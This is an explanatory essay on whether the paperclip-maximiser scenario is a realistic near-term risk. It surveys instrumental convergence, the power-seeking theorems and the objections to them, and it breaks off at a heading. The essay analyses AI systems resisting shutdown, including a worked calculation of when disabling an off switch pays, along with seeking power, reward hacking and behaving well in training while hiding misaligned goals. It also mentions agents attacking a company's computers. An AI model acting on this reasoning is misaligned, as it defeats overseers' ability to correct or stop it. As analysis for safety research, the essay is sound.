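# The Paperclip Maximiser and the Limits on AI Progress: Is a Runaway AI a Realistic Near-Term Concern?

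## What is the paperclip scenario, and what has to be true for it to happen?

The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment about a very capable artificial intelligence (AI) whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories, because nothing in its goal gives it a reason to stop or to spare anyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the story in 2003, and it became the standard example of how a machine could ruin the world without malice. Some researchers treat it as the outline of a real danger. Critics reply that it distracts from computing power, experiments, data and the slowness of the physical world, which determine how fast AI advances. The two sides often argue about different things, because the story combines several claims that can be true or false separately.

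### Bostrom's versions

Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) uses the paperclip example twice. The paper defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, and it first uses paperclips to show that such an intellect need not share human goals. Its sole goal could be something arbitrary, like making paperclips, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. The paper later describes how this could happen by accident. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the superintelligence turns the planet into a paperclip factory.

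Bostrom argues that even a very clever machine would keep its original goal, because an agent judges every option, including rewriting its goal, by the goal it has now. If an agent with goal X replaced it with goal Y, X would become less likely, so the agent would judge the change a mistake. He limits the argument to systems with a definite, explicit top goal, which humans, with their competing drives and ideals, may not have.

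Bostrom used the paperclip example to explain why building superintelligence requires care, not to argue against building it. He thought superintelligence could help with other dangers, such as weapons made with advanced nanotechnology, and concluded that the overall risk would be lowest if people built it with great care and as soon as possible.

In the better-known version, from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), an AI manages production in a factory, and its final goal is to maximise the manufacture of paperclips. Bostrom calls this kind of failure "infrastructure profusion", in which an AI puts most of the available resources into equipment for its goal, at human expense. He also describes "perverse instantiation", in which an AI satisfies the letter of a goal in a way its makers would hate. For example, an AI told to make people smile paralyses their facial muscles into permanent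 smiles. According to the summary of Bostrom's reasoning in *Superintelligence 12*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, a superintelligent AI would know what its makers meant but would still pursue the smiles, because they are its goal.

Bostrom also considers an AI that must make exactly one million paperclips, and capping the goal in this way may not stop it from using more and more resources. Suppose it values a world with exactly a million at 1 and every other world at 0. Its expected utility (the value of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability) then equals the probability that there are exactly a million paperclips. After a careful count that might be 0.999999. A recount with better sensors raises it to 0.9999999. The gain is less than one in a million, but stopping gains nothing, and using steel, power or land for the recount doesn't lower the AI's utility. So the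 AI builds better sensors, then more computers to rule out the chance that its memories are false, and never reaches certainty. Bostrom is more cautious, writing that such an agent would "quite possibly always" prefer to carry on.

*Paperclips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, looks for goals that avoid this trap and finds that a limit on quantity is not enough without a limit on time. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow had given the example of an AI that must fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible, and that would only delay the milk by stopping to amass resources. According to the post, that AI would fetch the milk and might then convert the Earth into computers to confirm that it had. A deadline of ten minutes works better, since after that the AI can do nothing more to improve the result. A quota of ten million paperclips a year may also be safe, because seizing the planet to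 check this year's count could provoke human resistance and so endanger next year's production, which is more likely than a miscount after thousands of recounts. This last argument seems weaker than the one about deadlines because it depends on people being able to resist, so it is least reassuring for the most capable AI. Still, the post does show that only some goals give an AI a reason to keep acquiring resources without end.

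### A goal that nobody chose

In his entry *Paperclip maximizer* on the forum LessWrong, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky defines the maximiser as an agent that takes whichever action it expects to lead to the most paperclips over the lifetime of the universe, with each paperclip counted in proportion to the number of seconds it lasts. Doubling the paperclips doubles the score, so the agent never has enough. The definition doesn't specify how an AI would come to have such a goal, and Yudkowsky's account of that differs from the factory story.

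In Yudkowsky's telling nobody asks for paperclips. According to LessWrong's *Squiggle maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, he has since explained that the humans in his example were aiming at some other goal, and the AI's internal processes settled on one that looks arbitrary from outside. The "paperclips" are tiny molecular shapes that happen to score highest by the measure the AI ended up with, which is why the entry now has "squiggle" in its title. Specialists call a wrongly specified goal an outer alignment failure, and a wrongly learned one an inner alignment failure. (Who thought of the paperclips first is unsettled. The LessWrong entry credits a message by Yudkowsky to a mailing list, while LessWrong's older *Paperclip maximizer* page credits Bostrom's 2003 paper.)

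Yudkowsky's version fits current practice better. Developers train a modern AI model by adjusting the many numerical settings of a neural network until its outputs score well. They do not write a goal into it, and its tendencies are whatever this process happened to produce. A common objection to the factory story, that no sane company would give an AI such a foolish order, therefore does not apply. But this version assumes that training produces strange and stubborn goals, and a thought experiment cannot provide evidence for that. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quoted in *Paperclips*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict that a superintelligence's real preferences would be complicated, practically impossible to anticipate and almost certainly out of line with ours, however its makers trained it.

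Both versions use paperclips as an illustration, not a forecast. According to the older LessWrong page, paperclips were chosen because people are very unlikely to build an AI with that goal and because paperclips, unlike curing cancer or winning a war, stir no feelings. *AI and the paperclip problem*, an economics column on the site VoxEU, describes the worry as total destruction that comes easily and from a trivial or innocent intention. Other examples make the same point, such as an AI whose only goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and which would also have a use for a planet's worth of computers.

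### The terms of the argument

An AI has a goal if it selects actions by how well they serve some outcome, whether or not it has feelings. An agent pursues a *final goal* for its own sake and an *instrumental goal* only as a means to something else. For example, most adults file tax returns because not filing would get in the way of everything else they want, though almost nobody wants to file one for its own sake. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses this example to illustrate instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will share instrumental goals such as surviving and acquiring resources.

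The same paper contains the standard statement of the *orthogonality thesis*, that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. A search for good plans can serve any goal, so a brilliant planner could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on a beach. He allows small exceptions, such as that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long, and that a very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal.

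The most serious philosophical objection is that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover moral truths, and that these would move it to act well. Bostrom replies that even if such truths exist, an agent could be superb at planning yet lack whatever faculty it needs to grasp them or be moved by them. Its skill at planning is what would make it dangerous. The reply succeeds, partly because he defines intelligence narrowly, but it supports only a modest conclusion. In a footnote he says that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, not how easy it would be to give a superintelligence a particular goal. The thesis therefore removes a reason to be confident that intelligent machines will be kind, without showing how likely they are to be unkind. Bostrom separately claims that an AI with a simple goal like making paperclips would be easier to build than one with human-like values.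 That is a claim about engineering, and the behaviour of real systems can count against it.

*Misalignment* means that an AI has goals or behaviour that its developers or users did not intend and would reject. For example, a customer-service model is misaligned in a small way if it learns to get good ratings from customers by promising them refunds it cannot give.

*Compute* is short for computing power, measured here in hours of use of specialised chips. A laboratory needs compute to test each new idea for training a model, and a test can take weeks. A *bottleneck* is an input so scarce that adding more of the others barely raises output. A bakery with one oven, for example, gains little from hiring a tenth baker. If ten thousand AI researchers had to share the chips that once served a hundred, most of them might spend their time waiting for results.

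### Five claims

Five things must be true for the paperclip scenario to be a realistic near-term concern, meaning within roughly the five years after December 2026.

1. **The AI pursues one goal without limit.** It behaves as a maximiser, with no point at which it has enough and no other aims that hold it back.
2. **That goal gives it reason to seek power.** Resources, self-protection and freedom from interference help with paperclips, so it goes after them.
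3. **Its abilities grow quickly past ours.** People do not get a long period in which to notice the problem and correct it.
4. **It can turn ability into control of the physical world.** Good plans become mines, factories and the defeat of whoever objects.
5. **This could happen soon.**

The first claim is open to doubt even as a matter of design. One commenter on *Superintelligence 12* cited the economist Herbert Simon's observation that people "satisfice", meaning they take an option that is good enough and move on to the next problem. The commenter argued that a sensibly designed mind would do the same rather than combine all its aims into a single score. Another commenter replied that human minds are messy products of natural selection, and that nothing stops an engineer from building a mind with one clean objective. Both can be right, because it may be possible to build such a mind even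 if doing so isn't sensible.

Bostrom's 2003 paper is boldest on the third claim. He thought the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years, through better hardware and the AI's improvements to its own code. The scenario also depends on self-improvement in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, a 2014 article on the site of the research centre CSER. In that retelling, the machine starts by collecting paperclips, realises that it would get more if it were smarter, and begins improving its own algorithms.

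The fourth claim is that the AI has the cognitive and physical means to bring any resource on Earth, including humans, under its control. This claim is easy to miss because the word "superintelligence" seems to imply it, but *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of the book, lists it separately. In 2003 Bostrom supported the idea with a list of technologies that a superintelligence would probably develop, including molecular manufacturing and weapons able to disarm a nuclear power. He also suggested that an AI on an isolated computer could persuade its handlers to release it, and cited as preliminary evidence an experiment of Yudkowsky's in which a person played the AI. The experiment shows that people can be persuaded in a role-play, which is weak evidence that an AI could take control of the planet.

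Bostrom never committed himself to the fifth claim. Salon's *Our weird robot apocalypse* (2014), an article about his book, reports his view that superintelligence might arrive within a decade, in 80 years, or never, though he did not think "never" was likely. He had already said in 2003 that human-level AI might take quite a while to reach and that the final stretch might still be sudden, so a long wait is not evidence that it will be gradual.

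The bottleneck objection bears on claims 3, 4 and 5. An AI that redesigns itself has to test its designs, and if tests need scarce chips, its abilities grow at the pace of the chip supply (claim 3). Mines and factories take time to build however good the plans are (claim 4). These delays also push back the date (claim 5). Benthall (2017) made an early argument of this kind in *Don't Fear the Reaper*. He took Bostrom's scenario to depend on an agent that rapidly improves its ability to predict its surroundings. Using a mathematical model of an agent that updates its beliefs as evidence comes in, he argued that there are important limits on how far such an agent can improve its predictions by modifying itself, and he rejected the catastrophe altogether for that reason.

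The objection doesn't affect claims 1 and 2. A shortage of chips could delay a maximiser by forty years without changing what it would do with the chips it had. Somebody can therefore accept every bottleneck argument and still believe that advanced AI would seek power. It is also consistent to expect very fast progress while rejecting the paperclip scenario's account of what an AI would want.

If each of the five claims had an even chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance of all five being true would be about 3 per cent. That is the chance of the paperclip scenario only if the scenario needs all five claims, and it may not need claim 3. The LessWrong entry describes a version with no sudden leap in intelligence, in which society hands over more and more of its work to automated systems and a moderately capable AI takes control of the rest by some fairly narrow trick. If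 that is possible, Benthall's limits would delay the scenario but not prevent it.

### Two meanings of "distraction"

Critics who call the scenario a distraction may mean that people who worry about it hold a false belief, which leads them to work on the wrong problem. Or they may mean that the worry could be well founded, but that people put it ahead of more urgent problems.

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes both complaints, false belief and bad priorities, in a passage that *Superintelligence 12* reproduces. He first argues that stories of AI takeover falsely project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, when the wish to dominate comes from natural selection in one species of primate. His complaint about priorities concerns a different scenario from Bostrom's, in which an evil genius builds a robot army on purpose. Pinker grants that this could happen in theory but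 says that there are more pressing things to worry about. He also writes that "being smart is not the same as wanting something", which is very nearly the orthogonality thesis. He and Bostrom agree that intelligence does not bring goals with it, but they disagree about claim 2, that an AI with no lust for power would seek power anyway because power is useful.

The two charges need different evidence. To show that the scenario is false, a critic has to refute claim 1 or claim 2, or show that some limit on AI's abilities is permanent. A critic who argues that it is too remote to be a priority can start with evidence of long delays, but also has to show that it draws attention away from more urgent problems and that work on it could safely wait. Bottlenecks in chips, data and construction are mostly evidence of delay, so by themselves they support the charge of bad priorities far better than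 the charge of error.

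## Would almost any goal lead a capable AI to seek power?

The case for power-seeking AI rests on power being useful for pursuing objectives, as the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). It doesn't require the wish to dominate that Pinker objects to. A machine with no ambition could still work out that it will make more paperclips if nobody can turn it off. It is harder to show that such a machine would take over the world, and doing so requires more assumptions than the early versions of the argument made explicit.

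### The shared instrumental goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the argument its first systematic form in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). The paper argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Such systems would try to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. They would also guard whatever they use to measure success, since an AI with a corrupted clip counter could stop making clips without detecting the change. A later piece on his website, *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), uses the example of a chess robot that wants only to win as many games as possible against good players. Even this seemingly harmless goal would give the robot a reason to avoid being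 unplugged, because it can't win games while it is off.

Bostrom's 2012 paper turned this into the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that certain instrumental goals would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed five such instrumental goals.

The paperclip maximiser has a reason to pursue each of them. It should survive because most of the clips it could make lie in the future, and nobody else is going to make them. It should keep its goal because if it came to want staples, it would make those instead. Improving its own thinking would help it find better plans, and better technology would let it make more clips from the same steel. It needs resources because making clips takes matter and energy. If the goal were to calculate digits of pi instead, little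 in the list would change. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, suggests that many if not all of these goals are forms of power-seeking, and recent writers mostly discuss them as such.

Some philosophers dispute particular items on the list. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, by three philosophers, argues that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong version called this a debate over words, because the AI to fear is one that wants its goal in the way Gandhi wanted to avoid murder. The commenter seems right about the paperclip maximiser, which would judge even a change of goal by how many fewer paperclips would be made.

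*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2026) rejects another item on the list, self-improvement. It can conflict with goal preservation, since an AI that cannot be sure a smarter successor would share its goal has a reason not to build one. That could slow a runaway AI even if chips were plentiful. But it would not restrain an AI that had found a reliable way to pass on its goals, or one that was improving AI systems because its developers had told it to.

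### An AI with an off switch

Omohundro and Bostrom describe incentives for a capable AI to seek power. A small calculation shows what the strength of those incentives depends on.

Suppose an AI can make 1 million paperclips a year for 10 years. Each year there is a 10 per cent chance that its owners switch it off for good before it has made that year's clips. If it leaves the switch alone, it has a 90 per cent chance of making the first million, an 81 per cent chance of making the second, and so on. In millions of clips, it expects

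0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 5.86

Alternatively, it could spend the first year trying to remove the switch, making no clips that year. With probability *p* it succeeds and makes 1 million clips in each of the nine remaining years. If it fails, it makes none. Its expected output is therefore 9*p* million clips, which is better than leaving the switch alone only if *p* exceeds 0.65. An AI that cared only about clips and put its chance of success at 60 per cent would leave the switch alone.

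At *p* = 0.9 it expects 8.1 million clips from trying, which is 2.24 million more than it would get by carrying on. Now give it a second value. Suppose it dislikes overriding people and counts doing so as equivalent to losing some number of clips. If that number is above 2.24 million, it leaves the switch alone even though it would probably succeed. How much reluctance is enough depends heavily on how far ahead the AI looks:

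| Years of production | Clips expected if it leaves the switch alone | Clips expected if it tries to remove it | Chance of success needed | Reluctance needed to stop it at *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.10 million | 3*p* million | trying never pays | none |
| 10 | 5.86 million | 9*p* million | 0.65 | 2.24 million clips |
| 100 | 9.00 million | 99*p* million | 0.09 | about 80 million clips |

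Over 100 years, trying to disable the switch is worthwhile even with a one-in-ten chance of success. An AI that leaves the switch alone will almost certainly be turned off within a few decades, so a longer horizon adds almost nothing to the number of clips it can expect to make, while an AI without a switch can make another million each extra year. The maximiser in Yudkowsky's definition has the lifetime of the universe to work in, which is far longer than the horizon in the bottom row.

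The AI's choice also depends on how likely it is to be switched off. If the owners had only a 1 per cent chance each year of using the switch, the AI would expect to make 9.47 million clips over ten years by carrying on. Spending a year finding a way to prevent a shutdown would yield only 9 million, even if it were certain to work, so the AI would have no reason to do it.

An AI with an ordinary goal has a reason to resist shutdown, but in many versions of the example other considerations outweigh it. The AI would resist if it had a good chance of succeeding, a long time horizon and little else that it cared about. The paperclip story assumes all three.

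### What the power-seeking theorem proves

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to replace the informal argument with a proof. They use the standard model of reinforcement learning, the method of training an AI by rewarding it. An agent moves between a finite number of states, and a reward function assigns a number to each state. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones, so an agent with γ close to 1 is patient. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing moves that collects the most discounted reward possible.

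Their definition of power starts from the idea that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. The power of a state *s* is

POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over *R* of [*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *R* is a reward function, and *V*\* is the total discounted reward that an optimal agent would collect under *R*, starting from *s*. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't control. The factor in front turns the total into something like an average per step, so it doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1. A state is therefore powerful if an agent starting there could do well under many different reward functions.

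Their main illustration is a diagram in which the agent starts at a junction with three exits. One exit leads to a shutdown state that the agent can never leave. The left exit leads to two states, and the agent can stay in one but only pass through the other. The right exit leads to two states, and the agent can stay in either. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. The shutdown state has a power of 1/2, because the agent gets the same reward forever and that reward averages 1/2. Each state on the right has a power of 2/3, because the agent can stay in whichever state has the higher reward, and the higher of two random draws averages 2/3. The state on the left where the agent can stay has a power of about 0.58 for a very patient agent.

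The proof rests on symmetry. If a reward function makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the reward on the shutdown state with the reward on one of the right-hand states makes going right the best choice. Each reward function that favours shutdown can be matched in this way with one that doesn't, so shutdown can't be best under most reward functions. It is usually best under fewer than half, because there is more than one state to swap with. If we ignore the left-hand exit, for example, there are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to the shutdown state and the two right-hand states. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of them, so a patient agent avoids it in the other four. With *n* other states to settle in, the agent avoids shutdown in *n* out of every *n* + 1 arrangements. Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the video game Pac-Man, in which death leads to a single "game over"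 state and staying alive leads to thousands of possible outcomes. Under most reward functions the best play avoids immediate death, though most of those functions look nothing like the game's own scoring.

In the theorem, "most" refers to the rearrangements of a reward function, each counted once. It does not mean that engineers are likely to build an AI with one of those reward functions. Turner and colleagues write that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they may find it hard to specify one that doesn't encourage power-seeking. They also state that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power, and they describe the step from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources at other agents' expense as a conjecture.

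Even in the model, more power isn't always the better choice. In one of the paper's counterexamples, moving north leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and moving north-east leads to one with a power of 2/3, yet north-east is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions. The more powerful state keeps an extra destination open, but it is a detour for an agent that wants to go somewhere else.

The theorem covers only optimal policies, which real systems rarely have. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, that the decision-maker is "retargetable". This roughly means that changing its settings can redirect it from one outcome to another. Many imperfect decision-making methods are retargetable, including some that involve learning. The result answers the objection that no real AI is optimal, but it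 leaves open whether a count of possible goals is evidence about the goals real systems have.

### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that defenders of the thesis move between claims of very different strength. The weakest claim is that power would help agents with many different goals. A stronger one is that such agents are likely to seek power. The paperclip scenario needs a still stronger claim, that they would seek power to a degree that would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity if they succeeded. Bostrom moves from the usefulness of an instrumental goal to its pursuit in one sentence, without specifying how far agents would pursue it.

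Thorstad notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He is like the AI with a second value in the off-switch calculation. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow similarly observes that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, since he values the money less than the time it would take. One reply is that a superintelligence could acquire resources with few drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says there would be few is already assuming something about the AI's desires.

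That answer is only partly convincing. Greater ability reduces some drawbacks of seeking power whatever the AI wants, such as the risk of failing, which is why a more capable AI has a higher *p* in the example. But if an AI is reluctant to override people, greater ability doesn't reduce that reluctance.

Thorstad thinks the theorem fails to show that seeking useful power would lead to catastrophe. Turner and colleagues define gaining power as becoming better placed to achieve one's goals, so an agent trying to save the whales gains power whenever it becomes better placed to save them. Resistance to shutdown explains why people couldn't easily stop an AI that was already trying to disempower them, but not why it would try.

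The usual reason given for expecting an AI to disempower people is that developers will fail to give it the values they intend. Thorstad accepts that they will fail to some degree. But an AI that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned and still no threat to anyone. To cause a catastrophe, an AI would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or so much weight to another goal that it outweighs that harm. He doubts that errors in training will go so far, and reports that a language model with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly refused to infect people with tumours to speed up the research. A refusal in conversation is weak evidence of what a much more capable agent would do, but it is fair of him to ask for an argument that the errors will be that severe.

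### Counting goals

One of Thorstad's objections is a thought experiment he calls Dreamland. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the network. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. In the simplified count above, with two right-hand states and one shutdown state, the agent avoided shutdown in two-thirds of the arrangements. If 98 Dreamland states replace the shutdown state, the highest reward falls inside Dreamland in 98 arrangements out of 100.

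A defender of the theorem can accept that result, but then the danger is easy to remedy by building AI with a Dreamland to go to. Or the defender can say that a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as one because they are so similar. Thorstad has some sympathy with that response, but it abandons the theorem's method, because the argument that an agent would avoid shutdown also depended on counting states as if each were equally likely to be the one the agent wants.

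The second response seems better, and it weakens the theorem considerably. A paperclip maximiser would not enter Dreamland, however many states Dreamland had, because there are no paperclips there. It would avoid shutdown for the same reason. Its goal explains both choices, regardless of the number of states.

Thorstad then questions whether the rearranged reward functions matter at all. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a person who likes robbery. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more rearrangements that favour crime, but it doesn't make Thorstad any more likely to have been a criminal. He didn't get his values at random from his upbringing, and he argues that an AI doesn't get its values at random from training either.

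Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, offer the most direct reply. They agree that training shapes an AI's goals, but point out that it constrains them only in the situations that come up. Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. An agent could therefore play perfectly with either goal, reaching the coin or reaching the end. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Krakovna and Kramar call goals that fit everything an agent did in training "training-compatible". Rearranging the rewards on states the agent never visited doesn't change its behaviour in training, so the rearranged goals are training-compatible too, and the swapping argument can be applied again to the unvisited states. In a new situation with a shutdown option and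 *n* suitable states that the agent can keep returning to, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the training-compatible goals lead it to avoid shutdown.

This is an advance because the random element now covers only what training left open. Krakovna and Kramar list several assumptions the proof needs. The agent must learn a goal, it must be patient, and the new situation must be so different that no state from training is reachable from it. They also assume that training picks a goal at random from the compatible ones, which Thorstad denies. A person who has never had the chance to rob a bank has values compatible with robbing one and with not robbing one, but nobody concludes that the two are equally likely. People carry over what they have learned to new cases. CoinRun shows that an AI can carry over the wrong lesson, but the agent there kept doing something it had done throughout training rather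 than picking up an arbitrary new aim. Studying what trained models do would settle more than further counting of possible goals.

Turner has himself doubted whether such results apply to trained systems. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, which Krakovna and Kramar cite, he argued that an agent may not learn to optimise the reward used to train it. The original theorem concerns agents that do optimise a reward function. If training instead produces, say, a collection of habits that happened to earn reward, knowing which policies are optimal is little help in predicting what the AI will do.

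*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that training could make matters worse. An AI with broad misaligned goals would behave as people prefer as long as it expected them to penalise anything else. This behaviour would earn high reward, so training would reinforce the misaligned goals behind it. When the AI noticed that training was over, it would seek power more directly. If so, good behaviour in training is weak evidence of good values, and Thorstad's comparison with human upbringing is less reassuring. But the argument starts from an AI that already has such goals, so it is a better explanation of why they would survive training than of where they came from.

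### If the goals really were random

Gallow grants Bostrom much more than Thorstad does. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, and assumes that her desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, with no outcome favoured in advance. He then asks what she would be likely to do.

If Sia has only two options, the answer is that nobody can tell. For every set of desires that makes the first option better there is a mirror image that makes the second better, so the odds are even, whatever the options are. With three or more options, or with a series of choices, Gallow does find some biases:

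- Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance. The value of an act with many possible outcomes is an average of many random desires, so it tends to be middling. An act with one sure outcome is more often very good or very bad, and therefore more often the best available. The effect can be small. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, the chances are 38, 33 and 29 per cent.
- She leans towards choices that allow her more choices later.
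- In many decisions she leans towards keeping her desires. Suppose that if she keeps them she can choose between two outcomes, and if she changes them she will end up with a third. Each of the three is equally likely to be the one she now likes best, so she keeps her desires two times out of three.

The last of these supports Bostrom's list, but Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or self-improvement. He uses a game of Russian roulette to show that even a preference for having more choices isn't a preference for staying alive. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or pull the trigger, which carries a 1-in-6 chance of death but gives her another choice if she lives. If she commits to a plan in advance, she is, all else equal, much more likely to pull the trigger, because many more of her possible plans begin that way.

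Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either. Tarsney fairly replies that, in practice, even a 50/50 chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. Gallow's results don't rule that out, but they do undermine Bostrom's stronger suggestion that catastrophe is the default outcome.

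Gallow's results differ so much from the theorem's partly because he lets Sia care about how an outcome is reached as well as the outcome itself. If her desires are drawn at random, she might dislike interrupting her calculation of pi to seize the planet. Allowing such desires is reasonable when the question is about almost any goal, but it is less relevant to a paperclip maximiser, which by definition has no preferences about its own conduct.

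Tarsney recovers more of Bostrom's thesis by looking only at final outcomes. He defines power as the range of probabilities that an agent could give to the various outcomes. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose a position that lets it do everything another position does, and more. If the position widens its options in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will accept some risk to get there. Survival fits this pattern fairly well, since a living agent can usually get the same outcome as a dead one by doing nothing. So does free information, since an agent can always ignore it.

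Real options are rarely that easy to compare. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. For example, an agent might choose between two positions that each have ten possible outcomes. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that finds one outcome terrible and the rest fine prefers the first position, because it can rule that outcome out. An agent that wants only one of the ten prefers the second, which raises its chance of success from 1 in 9 to 1 in 4. Which position offers more power therefore depends on the agent's goals, which are unknown.

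The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for any agent of this kind, and Tarsney shows that near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. He concludes that the thesis predicts most about AIs with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. It may predict relatively little in a world like today's, where even the strongest actors have rivals and a bid for power carries great risks. The argument that AIs would seek power therefore depends partly on how capable they become. If a shortage of chips or factories limited an AI's abilities, it would also lower the AI's chance of removing the off switch this year, though a maximiser with a long enough horizon could wait.

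## Do AI systems trained today behave like single-minded maximisers?

Today's trained models mostly look like they are trying to score well on the task at hand and sometimes making mistakes. Very little of their behaviour looks like pursuing one goal without limit. Trying to score well was still enough to lead hundreds of AI agents to attack another company's computers in July 2026.

### From predicting text to earning rewards

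A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers usually train it in two stages. First they train it to predict the next token in a very large amount of human writing. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes whatever led to high scores more likely. Depending on the task, the grader is either a mechanical check, such as whether a program passes its tests, or a second model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer.

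The first stage of training gives the model no goal in the outside world. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, point out that a language model before reinforcement learning is a dynamical system, a process in which each state leads to the next, rather than an optimiser, which looks for whatever scores best on some measure. They expect that turning a model into an optimiser takes considerable effort, because very few dynamical systems optimise anything. They see no reason to think it is easier than training in other properties.

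Learning to predict text gives a model human habits. The commentary *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025), on the site AI Frontiers, argues that the classic arguments would have led people to expect a tendency to maximise as reasoning improved. Language models instead became excellent reasoners largely by imitating people, and they do not seem to maximise anything. The commentary warns, however, that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers could pull models away from the human-like goals they picked up from text. That kind of training resembles how the board-game program AlphaZero learned to win, using strategies that people sometimes cannot follow.

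Developers can train a system hard towards an objective without the system having that objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in because people optimised its shape to do so, though the cap isn't searching for ways to keep water in. A neural network could be like the cap, or it could contain a search process of its own, with an objective that may differ from the one its developers trained it on. Either kind of network could score highly in training.

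*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* similarly argues that training keeps any pattern of thought that causes rewarded behaviour, even one as small as a disposition to put a closing bracket after an opening one. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes three kinds of model that could do equally well in training. The first has the goal of scoring well, or something very close to it. The second has a different, long-term goal and scores well as a means to it. The third is a "kludge" of many separate motives that together produce high scores. Since all three earn the same rewards, other factors must determine which one training produces. The essay suggests that training may favour a single goal that applies everywhere, because each new task reinforces it. It also suggests that a hidden long-term goal needs extra reasoning that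 training never uses, and that this reasoning might therefore fade.

If that is right, today's training is more likely to produce a model that aims for good scores than a paperclip maximiser. But the argument depends on guesses about what is simple for a neural network, and researchers have better evidence from how models behave.

### A wrong reward or a wrong lesson

Training can go wrong when the reward doesn't match what the developers intended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recalls an old case in which an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the course, because that was what the points rewarded. Researchers call this reward hacking.

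A model can also learn the wrong lesson from a correct reward, as the CoinRun agent did. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a network for detecting pneumonia in X-rays that learned to recognise which hospital had taken the picture. Its answers looked correct on the training images, but it had learned nothing about lungs that would help it at a new hospital.

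Either kind of failure could produce a paperclip maximiser. But the boat agent had no use for anything outside its game, and the X-ray network had no use for anything at all. To become dangerous in the way Bostrom describes, a system with a mistaken goal would also have to pursue that goal in every situation and take every good opportunity to advance it.

### Partial agents

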